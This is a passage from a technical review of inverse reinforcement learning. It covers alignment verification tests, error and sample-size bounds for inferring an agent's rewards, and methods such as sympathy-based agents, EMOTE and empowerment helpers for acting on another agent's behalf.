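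The tester can check the conditions by asking for the robot's weights, its rewards in enough states, or its action values, or by asking which of two paths it prefers. In a small grid where the robot had to reach a green cell and keep out of water, two such comparisons were enough to verify any robot of the assumed kind. One tested whether the robot preferred reaching the green cell to wandering further, and the other tested whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

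If the tester can see only the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently the next time it reaches that state. Brown and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the states to test. In random grids, the most accurate one selected paths that would teach the person's rewards to a learner. Another, which selected states where the best action was much better than the average one, needed far more questions and a carefully chosen threshold.

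People rarely know their reward function, so the last version builds the test from their preferences. An algorithm shows a person pairs of paths, records which path they prefer in each, and removes redundant pairs. For an approximate test, it also removes pairs whose estimated difference in value is below ε. The robot passes if it prefers the same paths as the person in the remaining pairs.

Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of those tests had been cut from 100 questions to six. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 initial answers. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate. That figure is more relevant for checking an estimate of human values, but the study was small, so the method's reliability with people is still largely unknown.

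A robot that passes an alignment test in one environment may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that testing in two specially built environments is enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions, transitions and discount factor change. The tester would have to know the true rewards, be free to build any environment, and see the robot's complete optimal policy in both test environments.

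## Deciding whether the estimate is accurate enough to act on

Most of the measures above compare an estimate with known values. An observer that has only a record of visits must work out how large the estimate's errors could be and how much harm they could do. We assume for now that the observer chooses only for the observed agent's benefit. An observer with goals of its own would also need a common scale for the two sets of values.

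### Half the action gap

The simplest way to use estimated action values is a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. If every estimate is off by less than half the action gap, the greedy action is the best one. The best action's estimate is less than half a gap too low and any other action's is less than half a gap too high, so the best action still has the highest estimate.

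At H, the optimal action values are 4.74 for right and 3.84 for left. The gap is 0.9, so right still has the higher estimate if each error is below 0.45. For example, estimates of 4.30 for right and 4.28 for left are both off by 0.44, but right is still higher.

Larger errors in the two estimates are also harmless as long as the error in their difference stays below 0.9. In the record with 71 moves to the right and 29 to the left, the estimated difference had a standard error of 0.22, so only an error of about four standard errors would reverse the order.

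The half-gap condition may explain why rough estimates were good enough in the 2013 experiment, although Potapov and Rodionov did not report the gaps.

### The worst case

If some errors exceed half the gap, the observer will make mistakes in some states. Their total cost still has a limit. If every action value is off by at most e, the greedy policy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, whatever the starting state. The proof is short:

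1. Take the state in which the greedy policy loses most, and call this loss M. Let a be the best action there and b the action that the observer takes.
2. The observer takes b because its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a. Each estimate is off by at most e, so the true optimal value of b is at most 2e below that of a.
3. The observer may make further mistakes after b. They start one step later and cost at most M from any state, so they add at most γM.
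4. Therefore M ≤ 2e + γM, which gives M ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves this as a corollary of a result about state values. If the observer knows the rewards and transition probabilities but its estimates of the state values are off by up to e, it loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ). The extra γ appears because state values affect a decision only through the next state. If the rewards are also off by up to α, the bound increases by 2α/(1 − γ).

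With errors just under 0.45, the bound for action values is almost 9, but the largest possible loss from H is 4.74, from always going left, and the actual loss is zero. The bound is this loose partly because the proof allows for a mistake at every step, while the agent has a choice only at H, on every second step. Counting only those steps reduces the bound to 2e/(1 − γ²).

| Largest error in the action values | General bound | Bound counting only choices at H | Largest actual loss from H |
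|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 8.80 | 4.63 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 9.20 | 4.84 | 4.74 |

The improved bound is nearly exact in the last row, where the errors can make the observer go left every time. In the other rows it is still far too high, because it increases steadily with the error while the actual loss stays at zero until the error reaches half the gap.

The general bound is most useful to an observer who knows nothing about the gaps. Suppose the observer wants to lose at most 0.5 from any state, which is Brown and colleagues' criterion for approximate value alignment with a tolerance of 0.5. The bound guarantees this only if all action values are accurate to within 0.025. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* say that the version of the bound for state values is probably loose. They also show that choosing an action that looks up to ε worse than the best-looking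 one adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the loss.

Calculating e also requires the true values. Singh and Yee mention a way to bound e without them, by measuring how badly the estimated values violate the Bellman equation. However, an observer of another agent would have to use estimated rewards in that equation, so this check can detect mistakes in planning but not mistakes about what the agent wants. If the observer wrongly assigned the reward of 1 to L and then calculated all the values correctly, the check would find no error.

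Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss may still be far from succeeding. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal ten steps away, and its discount factor is 0.5. A policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.001 compared with the optimal policy.

### Why the actual loss is usually smaller

In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand explains why policies are often nearly optimal even when the value estimates behind them are inaccurate. Suppose a state has two actions, and each action's estimated value is off by at most e. If the true values differ by more than 2e, the greedy policy chooses correctly. Otherwise it may choose the worse action, but it loses no more value than that difference, which is at most 2e.

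How much this helps depends on how common small gaps are. Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a gap above zero but no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ, where a state counts in proportion to how often an optimal agent visits it. A higher ζ means fewer small gaps. Only states with gaps up to 2e can cause a loss, their share is at most c(2e)^ζ, and each mistake costs at most 2e. Multiplying these gives

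average loss ≤ C × c × (2e)^(1+ζ)

where C accounts for later steps and for the states that the observer's policy might reach. With ζ = 0 there is no restriction on the gaps, and the loss can be proportional to the error, as in the older bound. With ζ = 1, halving the error reduces the bound to a quarter.

In Farahmand's example, a walk along a chain of 500 states, each tenfold reduction in the error cut the loss by a factor of about 70. His theorem covers only problems with two actions per state. The three-state example is an extreme case because its only choice has a gap of 0.9, so there are no small gaps.

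### How many visits are enough

Hoeffding's inequality relates accuracy to the length of the record. If an agent makes n independent choices, the probability that the observed share of an action is at least t below its true probability is at most exp(−2nt²).

The observer ranks R above L if the agent goes right on more than half of its visits to H. The true probability is 0.711, so the observer fails only if the observed share is at least 0.211 too low. Setting exp(−2n × 0.211²) to 0.05 gives n = 34. About 34 visits to H, or 68 steps, are enough to rank the two sides correctly with 95% confidence.

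If the gap were 0.1, the agent would go right only 52.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 2,400 visits. For small gaps, the required number of visits is roughly 24/(β × gap)², so halving the gap quadruples it. An agent that follows its values more strictly requires fewer visits, about 100 for a gap of 0.1 when β = 5. Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative numbers because it holds for any probability. An exact calculation for β = 1 gives about 15 visits for the gap of 0.9 and 1,100 for the gap of 0.1.

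The choices that are hardest to rank are also the ones where a mistake loses the least value. The table shows this for an agent with β = 1. The last column multiplies the probability of a wrong ranking by the value lost in one wrong choice (the gap).

| Action gap | Visits for 95% confidence (Hoeffding) | Chance of a wrong ranking after 100 visits | Expected loss per choice after 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
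| 0.9 | 34 | under 0.001% | under 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 31% | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 240,000 | 48% | 0.005 |

With a gap of 0.01, the observer is almost guessing, but a wrong choice loses only 0.01. The expected loss peaks at 0.034, for a gap of about 0.15. So even an observer who doesn't know the gap can say that 100 visits leave an expected loss of at most 0.034 per choice, and that four times as many visits would halve that bound. Insisting on 95% confidence for every pair of actions would waste most of the observer's time on choices that hardly matter.

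These numbers apply to one state and one check. An observer who wants to be 95% sure of ranking two actions correctly in all of 51 states has to allow for an error in any of them, which raises the requirement from 34 to 78 visits per state when the gaps are 0.9. An observer who checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks clear also needs wider intervals. Lindner and colleagues handle both problems by including the numbers of states, actions, steps and visits in the logarithm that sets the width of their Hoeffding intervals.

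The increase from 34 to 78 visits is modest, but the observer needs that many even in the states the agent enters least often. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an upper bound of log(S/δ)/p on the number of independent paths an observer needs to see every state on the agent's routes at least once. Here S is the number of such states, δ is the accepted chance of missing any of them, and p is the probability that a path includes the least likely state. With 51 states, 95% confidence and p = 0.01, the bound is about 700 paths.

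### Sample-size theorems for inverse reinforcement learning

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows how the environment works. Several theorems cover an observer who must learn the transition probabilities as well. Metelli and colleagues study episodes of T steps and an observer who can ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state. The goal is to find all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, with an error of at most ε for every state, action and step, and with probability at least 1 − δ. With S states and A actions, the number of samples is of the order

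(T³ S A / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

They prove that no method can do better on the hardest problems, and that sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Each factor has its own explanation:

| Factor | Why it appears |
|---|---|
| 1/ε² | As with counts of choices, halving the error takes four times as many samples. |
| S × A | The observer has to try every action in every state. |
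| T² | An error in a transition probability affects all the rewards that follow, which can add up over T steps. Squaring has the same origin as in 1/ε². |
| One more T | If the transition probabilities change from step to step, the observer has to learn them separately for each step. Otherwise this factor disappears. |
| log(1/δ) | More confidence is cheap. Going from 95% to 99.9% little more than doubles this term. |
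| S inside the bracket | The observer has to be right about every reward function that fits, so it has to know the whole distribution of next states and not just one average. |

In one of the problems used to prove the lower bound, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The observed agent doesn't take this action. An observer who overlooks it will accept rewards under which the agent's behaviour isn't optimal.

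The theorem describes how the required number of samples grows, but it doesn't give a practical sample size. With 51 states, four actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1, 97% confidence and transition probabilities that stay the same, the constants in the theorems imply that the hardest problem needs at least 69,000 samples on average, while equal sampling is guaranteed to need at most 14 billion. An observer planning a study would learn more by simulating its own problem.

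Most observers have no simulator and must reach a state before they can learn about it. Lindner and colleagues' method, AceIRL, repeatedly plans the exploration that should most reduce uncertainty about policies that might be optimal. It stops once its bound on the remaining loss is low enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, it needs at most on the order of T⁵SA/ε² samples, the same bound as for their version of equal sampling with a simulator.

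The power of T is higher than in Metelli and colleagues' result partly because ε now limits the loss over a whole episode. An error in the reward can recur at each of the T steps, so the reward must be T times as accurate, which takes T² times as many samples. The additional factor S is missing because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, the earlier analyses compare the estimate with one reference reward function instead of requiring accuracy for all the reference reward functions at once.

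Lindner and colleagues also prove a bound that improves when the action gaps are large, because the best action is then easier to tell from the others. In their test with four paths of different difficulty, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reduce the regret to 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. Random exploration needed 17,800, and a simpler version of AceIRL that went wherever uncertainty was highest needed 24,200. Equal sampling with a simulator needed only 1,900, so the other methods used most of their samples getting to the informative states. In small random environments, the choice of method made almost no difference.

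Newer results concern agents that choose by softmax. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error in predicting the agent's paths falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths. The error in the weights falls at the usual, slower rate of 1/√n, because the prediction error is a KL divergence, which behaves like a squared error. The theorem's measure of error in the weights also leaves out differences that don't affect behaviour, such as the reward in H in the three-state example.

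*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives guarantees for one reward function, chosen by least squares from all that fit. The estimate approaches this reward function as the record gets longer, but it may not be the agent's true reward function.

Small errors can matter more if the observer relies on the rewards having a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are zero almost everywhere or follow another simple pattern, and estimates the policy from the relative frequency of actions. Suppose a single reward explains the agent's choices in two states. The estimates for the two states will differ slightly by chance, so no single reward will fit both exactly, and a method that requires an exact fit will add rewards that don't exist. The paper therefore allows a margin of error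 around the estimated policy.

### Low average error with high regret

The guarantees above that limit the largest error all need accurate estimates everywhere. Metelli and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for an observer who learns only from paths, because some states may be almost unreachable. A low average error over the recorded visits is a weaker requirement, but it can hide a serious error in a rarely visited state, as in the Mirage example.

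Suppose that 0.3% of the agent's moves from H end by accident in a fourth state, W, where a step costs the agent 5 and leads back to H. The agent has no say in this, so its visits to W are no evidence of what it thinks of W. The observer, however, can take the agent there whenever it likes. Compare two estimates of the rewards:

| Estimate | Average error over the agent's visits | Regret from H |
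|---|---|---|
| Correct except for a reward of 0.7 in R instead of 1 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Correct except for a reward of 2 in W instead of −5 | 0.011 | 28.4 |

The second estimate's average error is about a tenth of the first's, but an observer who follows the second will take the agent to W at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available.

A lemma by Lindner and colleagues shows which errors matter. In discounted form, if r is the true reward, r̂ the estimate, d* the occupancy measure of the best policy and d̂ that of the policy that is best for the estimate, then

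regret ≤ Σ (d* − d̂)(r − r̂) / (1 − γ), summed over all states and actions

This holds because the policy that is best for r̂ earns at least as much estimated reward as any other. The observed agent's visits do not appear in the formula. An error counts only where the two policies' visits differ, so an error in a state that is hard to reach does little harm. An error in W can do more harm, because the agent rarely visits W but the observer can easily reach it. The formula gives a bound of 33.2 in this case.

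A low enough average error would still have prevented the mistake. W looks better than R only if its estimated reward is at least 6 too high. The agent spends only 0.15% of its steps in W, so an error that large adds at least 0.009 to the average. If the observer could be sure that the average error was below 0.009, it would not choose W. The less often the agent visits a state, the lower this threshold is, and it is zero for a state the agent never visits.

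Farahmand's factor C measures the same problem. For each future step, it takes the largest ratio between the probability that a policy is in some state and that state's frequency in the distribution used to measure the error. C is the discounted sum of these ratios for the policy that makes the sum largest. With perfect coverage and γ = 0.9, C would be 10. In the example with W, C is about 3,200 when calculated from the agent's visits. If a policy can reach a state that has a frequency of zero, C is infinite and the guarantee doesn't limit the error.

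### Searching harder makes it worse

An observer who compares more options is more likely to find one with a badly inflated estimate. Suppose the best option is worth 1 and the observer estimates its value exactly. The alternatives are worth 0, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A greedy policy, which picks the option with the highest estimate, chooses wrongly 2.3% of the time with one alternative, 21% with ten, and 90% with 100. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but with more alternatives there is a greater chance that at least one is overestimated by enough to exceed the best option.

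To protect itself, the observer can consider only actions that the agent has taken often enough, or judge each option by the lower end of its confidence interval. Either rule would exclude W after one or two visits, but also a useful shortcut that the agent doesn't know about. With a fixed record, some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work on this setting in which the observer estimates two sets instead of the exact set of rewards that fit. One set lies inside the exact set and the other contains it. The work proves that these are the closest such sets that the observer can learn.

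More data from similar agents may not help. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of maximum entropy estimation can stay above a fixed level even when a mixture of the observed agents comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour.

Where possible, the observer can get the missing information by letting the agent choose between R and W at H. An agent with β = 1 that knows what both are like will choose W less than 0.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, seven such choices are enough to rank R above W with 95% confidence.

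## Acting on the estimate when the observer has goals of its own

An observer that only wants to help the agent just needs to rank its options correctly. It makes the same choice whether the best option is worth 0.9 or 90 more to the agent than the next best.

An observer with costs of its own also has to decide whether the agent's benefit justifies them. Suppose the agent in the three-state example is about to go left, and the observer can redirect it to R at a cost of 0.6 to itself. The log ratio of the agent's past choices is 0.9, which fits both of these explanations:

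| Beta | Action gap | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

If the observer counts both agents' rewards equally, it should help in the first case but not the second. The agent goes right 71% of the time in both cases, so the observer can't learn which case it is in by watching for longer.

The benefit of helping also depends on what the agent would have done anyway. If the observer has to commit to helping before it can see which way the agent is heading, its help changes the outcome only 29% of the time. The expected benefit is then at most 0.26, so helping isn't worth giving up 0.6 in either case.

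### What behaviour leaves open

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this ambiguity for two players with opposed interests. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of the rewards to the temperature 1/β, so a careful player in a low-stakes game can behave exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes game. A theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that if β is known for a Boltzmann-rational agent, the scale of its rewards is known too.

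But β has no meaning without a unit of reward. In a simulation, the researchers choose the unit. For a person or an animal, doubling all the rewards and halving β describes the same individual, so the observer must still assume how its own unit compares with the individual's. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

Virk and colleagues fix the scale by assuming the overall size of the reward weights. Their method first estimates the ratio of weights to temperature, then rescales the weights to the assumed size. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated weights and temperature are both wrong by that factor, but the relative weights are still right. In simulated games, the relative weights stayed accurate even when the assumed size was ten times too large or too small. Relative weights are enough to describe a player's priorities,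 but an observer weighing those priorities against its own goals also needs to know the weights' actual size.

A rough idea of β may be enough for a particular decision. If redirecting the agent carries a penalty of 0.6, it is worthwhile when 0.9/β is more than 0.6, so the observer only has to know whether β is below 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the limit would be 9. With a record of only 71 moves to the right and 29 to the left, the limit for a penalty of 0.6 could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2. More data would narrow this range but would not show whether β is above or below the limit.

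### Matching the total size of the rewards

One simple convention is to give both agents' rewards the same total size. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a learning agent that shares a game with another agent whose policy is fixed. The learning agent sees the other's states and actions but not its rewards. It trains a neural network to predict the other's actions, treats the network's scores as action values, and computes rewards from them with the Bellman equation. These rewards are weights on events such as eating a pellet or opening a door. The learning agent then rescales these weights so that their absolute values have the same sum as those of its own weights.

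The agent maximises w times its own reward plus (1 − w) times the other's rescaled reward. The selfishness weight w changes with the situation:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−cρ))

Here ρ is the value of the next state to the other agent minus its value to the learning agent, divided by the largest absolute difference across the available actions. The constant c sets how strongly the weight w reacts to ρ. When an action is far better for the other agent than for the learning agent, w rises and the learning agent favors its own interests more, while w falls when the action is far worse for the other agent.

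In one test, the learning agent played Pacman and earned 50 points for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. With c = 1, the average weight w was 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. If the agent had predicted the next state accurately, w could not have exceeded 0.73, so its predictions were probably poor around Pacman's death. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more often, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. In two other games, the agent learned to open a door for the other agent even though this slightly reduced its own reward.

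The rescaling has a serious weakness, because the total includes constants that behaviour doesn't determine. Rewards of 0 in H, 1 in R and 0 in L lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 1, 2 and 1. After rescaling to a total of 1, R is better than L by 1 in the first version but only by 0.25 in the second. The observer would accept a loss of 0.6 to redirect the agent in the first version but not in the second.

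Something similar may have happened in Pacman. In the smallest maze, the method inferred that the ghost's penalty for each step was 257 points, almost as much as the 290 for being harmed. Pacman's own penalty for a step was 1. The ghost's step penalty made up about 40% of the total, leaving less for everything else.

### Using the observer's own values as the measure

Two years later, in *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues replaced the rescaling with a comparison to the learning agent's own values. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate.

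EMOTE does this with a neural network that learns to alter the other agent's situation, as little as possible, into one where the learning agent would take the action the other agent took. The learning agent then looks up its own action values for the altered situation and attributes them to the other agent. In games where each agent collects pellets of its own colour, the network typically recoloured the other agent's pellets to match the learning agent's and turned the learning agent's pellets into floor. People can inspect the altered situations to see what the system infers about the other agent's goals.

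The scale comes from assuming that the agents are analogous, which means that for everything one of them values, the other values something to a similar degree. Suppose the observer in the three-state example earns 2 for each step in L. It would imagine L and R swapped and conclude that the agent earns 2 in R, twice the true amount. If β is unknown, the observer can't detect the mistake from the agent's choices.

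Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE inside the earlier sympathy method, so they mainly compared the two ways of inferring and scaling rewards. In the door games, the other agent needed the door open. In the conflict games, the learning agent could earn points by harming the other agent.

| Share of episodes | Selfish | Earlier sympathy method | EMOTE, changing each feature | EMOTE, changing the whole image |
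|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door, game 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Opened the door, game 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Harmed the other agent, conflict 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Harmed the other agent, conflict 2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Won, conflict 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Won, conflict 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Many of these figures have a margin of 0.10 to 0.15, so some of the differences may be due to chance. EMOTE's advantage is clearest in the second door game and the first conflict game. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that the older method's rescaling made it do badly in the first conflict game. In a further game with three agents, EMOTE took fewer of the others' pellets than a selfish agent, but one older inference method did almost as well.

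They expect EMOTE to work poorly if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learning agent's, or don't correspond to any of them. For example, an agent that collects objects has little experience it can compare with another agent's goal of exploring.

### Finding the agent before modelling it

EMOTE's observer already knows which part of its surroundings is the other agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to find an agent and reconstruct its policy at the same time. Like EMOTE, their system starts from an agent's own way of choosing. It takes an agent trained on one task and adjusts it until it predicts what happens in another agent's environment:

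1. Convert the current picture of the environment into an internal state.
2. Predict the next state for each action that an agent might take.
3. Estimate the value of each action and turn the values into softmax probabilities.
4. Combine the predictions using these probabilities, and compare the result with what actually happens next.

Training reduces the difference found in step 4. It also penalises large departures from the original agent and predictions that leave the action uncertain.

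In the experiment, the original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food in a 15 by 15 grid. The observed agent had learned to reach the lower-left edge. A decoy wandered around the same grid at random, and the data did not label which of the two was the agent. The system then had to do the edge task itself, using the values it had learned. After 35 episodes, its average score over five runs was far better than a random walk's and approached the observed agent's.

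This result measures only imitation, because the system never acts for the observed agent's benefit. Kuhn and colleagues describe its task as "purely epistemic" and leave combining the two agents' policies to future work. The learned values may also have the wrong scale, because the penalty on uncertain actions favours large differences in value even if the observed agent's preferences are weak.

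Kuhn and colleagues consider the experiment a test of feasibility, not of robustness or scale. The grid was small and fully visible, with only one decoy. They chose the original agent by hand, and it was structurally similar to the observed one. They did not measure how much performance drops when the two agents or their tasks differ more. They also did not test several real agents at once, partly hidden environments, changing policies, or different penalty settings.

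### Keeping the other agent's options open

A helper can also avoid estimating values. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. They measure choice by the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps, by the entropy of its future state, or by the entropy of its next action. Entropy is higher when there are more possibilities and they are closer to equally likely. They reason that most agents benefit from having more options, whatever their goals. A theorem by Turner and colleagues supports this for environments with certain symmetries.

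In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch if it looked far enough ahead. In another grid, the apple was at the end of a blind alley. Some helpers with a short horizon stood in the entrance, which kept the leader out of a place with few options but also away from the apple. Helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor stayed out of the way.

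The helpers also did well in two larger games. In one, two agents had to stand next to an apple together to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because measuring how much choice the leader has gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when the leader is caught.

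The three-state example shows how the measure can fail. The entropy of the agent's choice at H is 0.60 when R gives a reward. If the helper blocks the reward and the agent adapts, the agent chooses at random and the entropy rises to 0.69. A helper that maximises this entropy would block the reward, because a clear preference lowers the entropy just as a lack of options does. Counting reachable states would give the helper no reason either to block the reward or to leave it. This failure could not occur in the experiments because the leader's policy was frozen.

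The method also doesn't solve the problem of the common scale. A helper that loses 0.6 by opening a door must still decide how much one more reachable state is worth. The helpers in these experiments had no goals of their own, apart from avoiding a small penalty for leaving the field in tag.

### How much weight to give the other agent

Even with a common scale, the observer has to decide how much the other agent's rewards should count. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are known. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

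Each agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + q and raises its partner's by 4 − q. Cooperating is therefore better when λ is above (1 + q)/5, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

When both agents had the same weight λ, they cooperated in half of the rounds at a λ of about 0.40 and in more than 80% at 0.50. But an agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner whose weight was 0, and scored 5 points less than its partner in every round. Learning to predict the partner did not protect the caring agent, because its weight was fixed, nor did it make a selfish agent start cooperating. An observer with goals of its own therefore needs a rule for when to stop helping as well as a good estimate.

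An error in the scale has the same effect as a change in this weight. An observer with λ = 0.25 that overestimates its partner's payoffs by a factor of two acts as if λ were 0.40.

The other agent's rewards may include concern for others or spite. An agent might go to R because it likes being there or because its presence annoys somebody else, and an observer may want to help only in the first case. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. The level is negative for a spiteful agent.

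They prove that an observer can separate the two parts if it sees every agent in two groups that differ enough in how the other members affect what happens. The observer can then determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. A wrong altruism level might explain the behaviour in one group if the rewards were adjusted to compensate, but the other group would require a different adjustment.

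The proof assumes that all agents have the same known β, which puts their rewards on a common scale. If one agent has β = 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer will estimate that agent's rewards at twice their true size and how much the other agents care about those rewards at half the true value.

In random games with three players, the best method's error in the altruism levels was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one, on a scale where guessing scores 1. A second test used three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred their rewards and replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, a more altruistic setting helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have with the true rewards. When a competing method inferred the rewards from one pair, a more altruistic setting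 didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

### When the record includes the observer's own influence

Once the observer starts helping, it changes the visits it learns from. Suppose it redirects half of the agent's attempts to go left, so that they end in R. The agent now arrives in R 86% of the time, and the log ratio of arrivals rises from 0.90 to 1.78. If the observer takes this as evidence of a stronger preference, it will help more often and push the ratio higher. An observer that wrongly believes the agent prefers L can reinforce its mistake in the same way. If it redirects more than 30% of the attempts to go right, most arrivals will be in L.

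If the observer leaves the redirected trips out of the record, it will still undercount the agent's attempts to go left, because all of those trips were such attempts. If it can see which way the agent is heading, it should count attempted moves instead.

This works only until the agent learns to expect the help. Because an attempt to go left ends in R half of the time, the gap between the two attempts then shrinks to 0.45, and the agent tries to go right only 61% of the time. To recover the original gap, the observer has to divide the log ratio by 0.5, the chance that an attempt to go left succeeds. The table shows the estimated gap at β = 1, where the true gap is 0.90.

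| Method | Before the agent adapts | After the agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Count arrivals | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Leave out redirected trips | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| Count attempted moves | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Count attempted moves and divide by 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The right method depends on what the agent expects. An observer that keeps using the third method will eventually estimate a gap of 0.45, decide that helping isn't worth 0.6, and stop. The agent will then learn to choose carefully again, and the observer will resume helping. If the observer redirected every attempt to go left, an agent that had adapted to this would have no reason to prefer either direction, and its attempts would provide no evidence about R and L.

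The simplest precaution is to rely on the record from before the observer started to act and give later visits little weight, but the observer will then be slow to notice changes in the agent's preferences. The alternative is to model both agents together. For example, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate how much choice the leader has given the helper's actions. Otherwise, the helper could increase the variety of future states just by moving around.

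Albarracin and colleagues model the partner with one term for its general tendency to cooperate and another for its reaction to the agent's earlier move. An agent that always cooperates can learn only the sum of the two terms, so it has to vary its behaviour to separate them. Villin and Dimitrakakis also use the influence of one agent on another as evidence, since an agent faces a different environment when its partners change.

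Most of the experiments in this section provide little evidence about feedback, because the other agent followed a fixed policy and so could not learn to expect help. Mao and colleagues' navigation task, in which the human responded to the robot, provides better evidence that an observer can keep learning while it acts.
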